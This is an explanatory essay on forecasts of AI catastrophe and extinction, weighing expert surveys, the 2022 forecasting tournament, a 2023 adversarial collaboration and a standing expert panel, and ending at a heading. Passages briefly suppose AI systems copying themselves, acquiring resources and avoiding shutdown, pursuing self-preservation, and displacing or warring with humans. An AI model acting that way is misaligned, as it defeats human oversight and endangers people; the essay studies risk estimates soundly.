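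Most of the people AI Impacts invited didn't reply. Grace compares her 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, who found a median of 26% but expected only about 10% for mailing lists of more than 20,000. Another survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. These comparisons show that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind, but not that the other 85% would have answered the same way. Nonresponse casts more doubt on the 2024 round. If 40% of the people who didn't respond would have given a probability of at least 10%, against 51% of those who did, the share among everyone invited would be about 41%, and their median would be below 10%.

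AI Impacts has mixed evidence about non-respondents. In 2023 women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Only 12 replied, and two cited consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

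Critics have also questioned the survey's wording and funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 questions and discussed effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Grace says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has had little reason to please anyone. She spent much of the money paying respondents about $50 each, to get answers from people who would otherwise not have taken part.

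She points out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%, and that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they read the word "extinction". The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four questions mention extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name their own main worry, only 3% of more than 4,000 named existential risk, Portfolio reports. The two results are compatible, as Portfolio says. Someone can give a 10% chance to the loss of human control and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here.

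The answers depend on wording, though, and AI Impacts lists this first among the survey's weaknesses. In 2023, the median was 10% for the question about inability to control AI and 5% for the general question. These answers are inconsistent if taken as one group's beliefs, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Perhaps the mention of control made a takeover easier to imagine. It makes sense to treat 5% and 10% from this survey as the same answer. Wording affected the answers about dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years when AI Impacts fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but within 34 years when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known faults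 of expert surveys, along with a possible surplus of researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

Some people also wonder whether respondents write 5% when they mean something far smaller, since the public's answers changed so much with the format in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her reply seems right about the median, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the lower quartile, because a 1% in this survey could mean anything from one in a hundred to practically never.

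AI Impacts does not dispute the two remaining objections. Staff at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies are publishing less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. Nobody knows which way this biases the result. In 2023, researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%, but industry researchers may not work on the most advanced models.

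The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. According to Portfolio, this doesn't make them less important. That is defensible for checking the level of an estimate, because the medians have moved slowly, but answers this old are useless for checking a change in September 2026.

### How selection moves the answer

The arguments about response bias concern which published AI researchers reply, but surveying a different population can also give a very different number. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

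The audience at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard gave higher estimates than the researchers. The organisers used the general version of AI Impacts' question, but added a bracketed remark containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for the gap from the researchers' 5%: the audience had chosen to come, the two surveys covered different kinds of people, the Harvard question had the extra remark and the ranges, and AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

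| Who answered | When | Median | Median as odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, general version | October 2023 | 5% | 0.05 | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, general version | December 2024 | 10% | 0.11 | 18.3% |
| Leaders in existential-risk work | February 2026 | 25% | 0.33 | 34% |
| Harvard event audience, beforehand | Late 2025 or early 2026 | 40–60% | about 1 | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience's odds are about nine times those of the researchers in the 2024 round. No plausible correction for non-response or phrasing within the AI Impacts survey would change the odds by close to that factor.

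The reader's 24% is almost exactly the median answer of the summit's leaders, who were asked nearly the same question with the same deadline. The match is not much of a check on her estimate, even though these people work on the problem. People usually take such jobs because they already think the risk is high, so a survey of them was bound to produce a large number. She also formed her estimate from articles and podcasts in which people like them do much of the talking, so the two numbers aren't independent.

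The leaders' number may also be high because they know the arguments about AI risk. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better.

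The pattern would look the same if worry came first and the reading followed, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary than people who find it silly. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first. In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave only slightly higher numbers than the rest, which suggests that study alone doesn't change people's estimates much. If learning the arguments typically raised someone's estimate from 5% to 25%, the difference should have been much larger. This is only weak evidence, though, because someone can think a lot about those effects without knowing the safety literature.

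### Surveys with a different idea of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the study behind Scribner's chart of "catastrophic harm". It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. It surveyed 272 people from 37 countries, among them AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The team tracked response rates for only two of its recruitment channels, through which 163 of 826 people (20%) took part. There is no response rate for the other 109 participants.

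For each type of risk, the experts divided their probability among several levels of harm over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one of which assumed that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The descriptions of the levels covered physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and less tangible harms, such as damage to rights and democracy.

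NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the threshold for the catastrophic level as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The reader's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher and doesn't count financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to pass the $100 billion threshold, but it isn't considered an existential catastrophe. The low threshold also helps explain why the experts gave 12.8% to false information, which could conceivably cost a great deal of money.

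NDTV reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. That can't be the total chance of such harm from AI, because Scribner's chart gives 21% for cyberattacks and weapons alone. It may be a rounded figure for a typical risk on the list. Either way, the study of 272 experts has no number that the reader can compare with her 20%.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This is very likely the survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October, since the figures match. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published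 or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that no journal had reviewed.

Cybernews did ask for a probability. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, not far from the 51% who gave at least 10% in AI Impacts' 2024 round. With 103 people, chance alone could move the result by almost 10 points in either direction, even if the sample had been random. The coverage does not define "catastrophe", so the reader can't tell whether to compare the figure with her 20%, her 24% or her 4%. By the rule in her checklist, she should leave it out.

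Almost two-thirds of respondents to the same survey found it very or somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Someone who gives that a 2% chance might call it somewhat plausible, and so might someone who gives it 60%, so these answers can't be converted into probabilities. The two-thirds figure is the share of researchers who gave those answers, not the probability of the risk. In the same group, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

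A Swedish survey from the same month had a much better question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the risk that advanced AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it between 60% and 80%, while others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Others said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A median leaves this last group out, so it describes only the researchers who were willing to give a number.

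## Reading the 2022 tournament and the gap between superforecasters and experts

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued with people who disagreed, whereas many of the AI Impacts respondents gave a first impression. One of the XPT questions was about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is nearly the same question the reader is trying to answer.

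The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that he and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in 2021. Toby Ord had recently published a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and many people were quoting it. Nobody had asked a large group the same carefully defined questions about AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger's team spent about six months on the definitions.

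### From private forecasts to team debate

The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. They found the experts by writing to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. According to the report that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history. The final group had 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. A median for "domain experts" on an AI question therefore comes from at most 32 people.

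Participants first made forecasts alone. Clancy (2023) writes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that superforecasters then joined online groups of other superforecasters, and experts joined groups of other experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated before their members submitted individual forecasts again. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022.

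The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers assigned each person at least 15. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could wait to see who was right about events up to 2030, but they needed another way to judge accuracy for later ones.

### Scoring a forecast for 2100

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Tournaments also can't pay out a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

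Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one person puts the probability of AI extinction by then at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. Their probabilities for survival are 99.62% and 97%, so by Bayes' rule, survival would raise the odds in favour of the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers instead used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their score depended on how close those predictions came.

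The superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the experts' was 12%. Suppose Ann's own forecast is 20%, and she predicts medians of 10% for the superforecasters and 15% for the experts. Ben's own forecast is 1%, and he predicts 3% and 8%. If the score is simplified to the sum of the squared errors in the predicted medians, Ann scores 7.87² + 3² = 70.9 and Ben scores 0.87² + 4² = 16.8. Ben wins because lower scores are better. Their own forecasts don't affect the score, so neither loses money by holding an unusual view.

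The method relies on the other people trying to get the right answer. If they are, working out the answer oneself is a good way to predict what they will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method works for questions whose answers people can soon check. For forecasts about 2100, the risk is that everyone shares the same error, because a participant who predicts that error then earns a high score.

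In the tournament, participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among all the AI experts and 3% among the best-scoring fifth of them. The median estimate of AI extinction was 0.38% among all the superforecasters and about 0.09% among their best-scoring fifth. This doesn't necessarily mean that better forecasters are less worried, or that the reader should be.

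There are two reasons to be careful about the superforecasters' better scores. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers; the two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are also a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

The other problem is that people tend to assume others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that people strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. When the group medians are low, people who assume others share their estimate score better at predicting them if that estimate is low. Low forecasts and high scores would then go together even if the low forecasts were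 wrong about AI.

### The medians

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's analysis of the AI questions, compares the superforecasters with the AI experts. The ratios in the table are calculated from the medians.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds | 35 | 7 | 6 |
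| **AI extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The reader's 20% for AI catastrophe is above both medians for 2100. Her odds are a little under twice the experts' and more than eleven times the superforecasters'. Her 4% for extinction is close to the experts' 3%. She differs more on timing, giving AI catastrophe a 10% chance by the autumn of 2036, while the AI experts gave it 5% by 2050. The tournament forecasts all predate ChatGPT, though, and forecasts made in 2026 showed a narrower gap between superforecasters and experts.

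The gap shrinks as the deadline moves further away. By 2030 the experts' odds of AI catastrophe are 35 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 they are only six times as high. Some of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger arrives. (The 2030 figures are so small that I would not lean on the exact ratios, since nobody knows how well people can tell one in ten thousand from one in a million.)

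The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. For a catastrophe of any kind, their median was 9% and the experts' was 20%. For extinction of any kind, it was 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% from memory as the figures for AI extinction, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause and are too high for AI alone.

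The groups disagreed much less on questions where they had some history to go on than on events that have never happened, with an AI catastrophe the clearest example. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that they gave similar forecasts for global warming, and that their 4% and 8% for a major natural pandemic were both reasonable given the historical record.

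Karger is cautious about the absolute values of all these forecasts. He told Rodriguez and Harris that most research on forecasting accuracy concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, and that researchers don't yet know how best to elicit forecasts of rare events. He thought the comparison between the groups was informative even if the numbers were too high or too low.

### What they argued about, and how little they moved

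The superforecasters' main argument about extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily hard, because people live on remote islands, in jungle villages and in the Sahara, which has a population of about two million. Hadshar quotes one team as arguing that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than to exterminate raccoons. The superforecasters also argued that armies would fight back. Others replied that an AI might use an engineered pathogen, or that militaries might put AI into nuclear planning without understanding it.

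These arguments matter more for extinction than for AI catastrophe. An AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching any remote villages. This may be why the superforecasters thought AI catastrophe nearly six times as likely as extinction, while the experts thought it only four times as likely.

Teams also argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive at all. Some thought that current methods would need another breakthrough, and that enthusiasts had been wrong before. But these doubts explain only part of the gap. When the institute asked people in a survey after the tournament to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

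These starting figures are lower than the ones in the table because not everyone answered the survey. Only 78 of the 89 superforecasters did, and without the others their median falls from 0.38% to 0.225%. A median that falls by two-fifths when about eleven people are left out isn't very precise. Individual views also varied widely. One participant gave AI extinction a 22% chance, seven times the experts' median. Another, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, recalled a teammate who thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

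Karger and colleagues report that in four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially moved the other group's views, even though the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them still didn't want to change their forecasts.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians. They argue that it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will ever show them to be wrong. Their data fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, where events would soon have proved them wrong. The reader's own estimate can drift for the same reason. But the superforecasters got no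 feedback about 2100 either, so this is hardly a reason to believe one side over the other.

### Complaints about the execution

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account of the tournament that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading university and company laboratories. Both accounts could be accurate, since the tournament's 32 AI experts were spread over many teams.

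A more serious worry is that the experts were self-selected. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Someone who already thinks extinction is plausible is more likely to join a long tournament about it, and perhaps more likely to finish. This would raise the experts' median, as it does at a summit on existential security.

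The superforecasters had critics as well. One participant wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the organisers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster although he "really" wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

Others complained of careless answers. Some people gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, and someone put the number of humans who will ever live in the future below 100. McCluskey thought 59 questions were too many to debate well and would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also thought the discussion became much less useful after a couple of weeks, yet it went on for nearly three months. Another participant recalled that people were already tired by the time superforecasters and experts met, and that the organisers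 no longer required participants to post.

The reading material may also have influenced the estimates. The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. One critic suspected that the experts stayed close to this number while superforecasters were better at ignoring it. A participant with a high estimate instead suspected that people saw a 10% figure on the list as the extreme view and didn't want to look crazier than that. If he is right, the list held estimates down. Both groups saw the same list, yet their estimates differed by a factor of eight in odds, so the list can't explain the gap unless it affected the experts far more. Still, it makes the experts' 3% less independent of earlier surveys than it looks.

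Alexander decided that the money probably hadn't distorted the results, since most of it rewarded persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and predictions of other people's answers. He lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still well above both groups', and admitted that he found it awkward to disagree with so many qualified people.

Karger says critics can complain about any such project that participants engaged too little, and that they should say how much engagement would be enough. Participants in the institute's next study spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have brought those participants to agreement.

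### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers or forecasters who disagree work together to find out why. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

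The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, forecasting, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even that small change had little to do with debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

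The concerned group's final estimate was 20%, the same as the reader's, but the study counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, to which she gives 6%. Her odds on that question are about a quarter of the concerned group's and more than 50 times the sceptics'.

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that people had not engaged properly or understood one another. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this explanation, because participants had put in the time and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Some commenters on the institute's summary of the study were not convinced. One noticed that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position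 left this out.

Another commenter objected that the organisers had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so it was unsurprising that they stayed sceptical. That is true, so the 0.12% describes these eleven people and not superforecasters in general. But the tournament's superforecasters, who weren't chosen for their views on AI, hadn't moved either. One of the sceptics' two domain experts argued that the result still carried some information, because the extra reading could have shown the sceptics flaws in their thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, but it didn't.

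### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

The second explanation was that the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events would gradually settle the argument. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was saddest not to find support for this one.

To test it, participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. For each crux $C$, a participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe $U$ after a yes and after a no. For anyone whose beliefs are consistent, these must average out to the current estimate:

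$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(U\mid \text{not }C)$$

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger said the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The table shows those figures beside those of an invented concerned participant.

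| | Chance of a yes | Estimate now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 30% | 23% | 30% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.9 | 29.0 | 19.9 |

Neither answer would bring these two close to agreement. If the answer is no, the concerned participant lowers her estimate by only three percentage points, because years will have passed without a danger she half expected, but she still thinks later systems could be deadly. If the answer is yes, the sceptic multiplies his estimate by ten, but she raises hers too, and the gap in percentage points grows.

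The real pair of participants with the median result had a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the METR question would reduce the gap to 21.48 points on average, a fall of about 5%.

The 5% figure depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. A sceptic's move from 0.1% to 1% barely changes that gap, so the figure mostly reflects how little the concerned participants expected to lower their estimates. Measured in odds, the gap would change much more after a yes. In the table, the concerned participant's odds are now about 300 times the sceptic's, and they would be about 275 times as high after a no and about 42 times after a yes. A yes would therefore change the sceptics' view a great deal, but they think a yes is very unlikely. They told the institute that they distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk and would respond to demonstrations of dangerous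 abilities in real systems.

The two sides also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants' top cruxes mostly involved research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and the possibility of a war between major powers that might speed up AI development. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. The economic effects of AI over the next few years were not a strong crux for either side, and neither were many measures of AI's abilities.

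Another good crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would assume their peers had learned something important. But if many forecasters are waiting for one another to change their minds, that could partly explain a stable median.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. I don't think that follows, since two people could disagree about catastrophe only because one expects some event before 2030 and the other doesn't, and whether it happened would then settle the matter. The study looked for a disagreement like that and didn't find one. Both groups in the original tournament had also given similar forecasts of AI's scores on three standard tests for 2030, yet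 their estimates of the risk still differed. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups have since turned out to have underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially.

### Where the two sides agreed, and what they assumed

The remaining explanations concerned the distant future and people's worldviews, and the institute found substantial evidence for both. The groups agreed that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work would probably exist by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%.

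The two groups also came close to agreeing about the very long run. The institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The longer period and the wider set of outcomes both helped narrow the gap, but the answers don't show which mattered more. Many of the sceptics were worried about AI, and several said a 1% risk of losing most of humanity was far too high.

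The groups disagreed widely about timing. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The 405-year gap is remarkable because the two groups agree about AI's abilities in 2100. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the gap to the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they want a lot of evidence before predicting a sudden end to humanity. The concerned participants start from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals there died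 out.

The concerned participants also gave more weight to long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the sceptics doubted that these were much use for predicting the future. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a long argument, whatever their intellectual tastes, because someone who expects things to go on as before can just point to the past. Another agreed but still thought that needing a long argument was a bad sign for the concerned side, since such arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade careful people with good forecasting records. A third replied that those records came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had equally good records.

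Evidence from the next few years could still change some participants' minds, as the sceptics' reaction to the METR question shows. But the two groups had read the same material, understood most of each other's arguments and expected similar technical progress, and their odds still differed by a factor of about 200. Most of that gap comes from their assumptions about how fast the world can change and how far to trust an argument about something unprecedented.

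The reader can work out which assumptions her own estimate depends on. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that AI displaces humans as the main force in the world by 2100, and a 25% chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity if it does, so her estimate is 20%. Someone who expects this displacement around 2450, as the median sceptic does, might give it only a 10% chance by 2100. If he agrees with her on the 25%, his estimate is 2.5%, close to the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%.

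She took the 80% from the same articles and podcasts as the rest of her estimate, and had never noticed that it was a separate assumption. She now writes the 80% and the 25% next to her 20% estimate, so that if the estimate changes she can see which of the two changed.

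## Reading standing panels, prediction markets and automated forecasts

The 2022 tournament collected its last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. Readers who want forecasts informed by the AI systems of 2026 can use a standing panel that answers new questions every month, prediction markets and forecasting websites, or a dashboard on which AI models forecast the risk.

### The expert panel

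The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. About once a month, it sends the same people a new set of questions, called a wave. The participants include more than 300 experts (mostly computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and specialists in AI policy), about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They explain their forecasts in writing.

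Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risk and used the reader's threshold for an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of such a catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's conditional answers below, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the unconditional ones.

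| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The reader's estimate of 20% by 2100 is four times the panel's 5%, and her odds are nearly five times the panel's. If she is certain that progress will be rapid, she should compare her estimate with the 10% instead, and her odds are then a little over twice the panel's.

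She probably isn't certain how fast AI will progress, so she can weight each scenario by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 60% chance, slow progress 10%, and something in between 30%, and assumes the panel would give the in-between case about 5%. The panel's figures then come to 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 7.7%. This is approximate, because medians can't be combined exactly this way, as means can. Her belief in fast progress therefore explains only a small part of the gap between her estimate and the panel's. Most of the gap must come from what she expects powerful AI to do once it exists. In her own breakdown, that is the 25% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity if it displaces people as the main force in the world.

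The 23% for rapid progress in LEAP's first report is the share of the panel that participants expected to say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. She might prefer to use the panel's own probability of rapid progress, but this figure doesn't give it. Expecting 23% of a jury to vote guilty is different from giving a conviction a 23% chance. The report's original wording made the figure look like a probability, and the institute corrected it after critics pointed out the difference.

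Her estimate differs from the panel's even more in timing than in overall probability. She gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by autumn 2036, whereas the median expert gives it 2% by 2050, or 5% if progress is rapid.

In their written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as caused by AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Someone who thinks this way will count a war fought with AI weapons as an AI catastrophe, and readers have to decide whether they would too.

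### Have superforecasters and experts moved closer?

The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about it by a factor of six in odds, as they did in 2022. The two groups have moved closer on many related questions, and superforecasters now expect more from AI than experts do on some of them.

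Wave 8, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On the answer scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median superforecaster expects it to happen in 2047, three years before the median expert does.

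In Wave 9, superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. (The reader's threshold is about 16 million times higher than 50 deaths, so neither figure belongs beside her 20%.)

People can agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about catastrophe, as the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried participants showed. In Wave 8, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, so superforecasters still seem more optimistic about AI's effects. My best guess is that the gap on catastrophe has narrowed but not closed.

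The LEAP experts' 5% for 2100 and 2% for 2050 both lie almost exactly halfway, in log-odds, between the 2022 forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for 2100, but they were a small, self-selected group. LEAP asks a much larger and more varied one, which alone could account for its lower number, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried since 2022.

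LEAP can't yet show whether the experts' view of AI catastrophe has changed, because the Forecasting Research Institute hasn't published the same people's answers to the same catastrophe question from two waves, as it has for the question compared between Wave 1 and Wave 8. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, asked about the benefits of AI. In its report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. The panel's risk figures therefore date from before the warnings of September 2026, and the reader can't use them to check whether her alarm that month was reasonable.

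### Why a price on extinction is a poor probability

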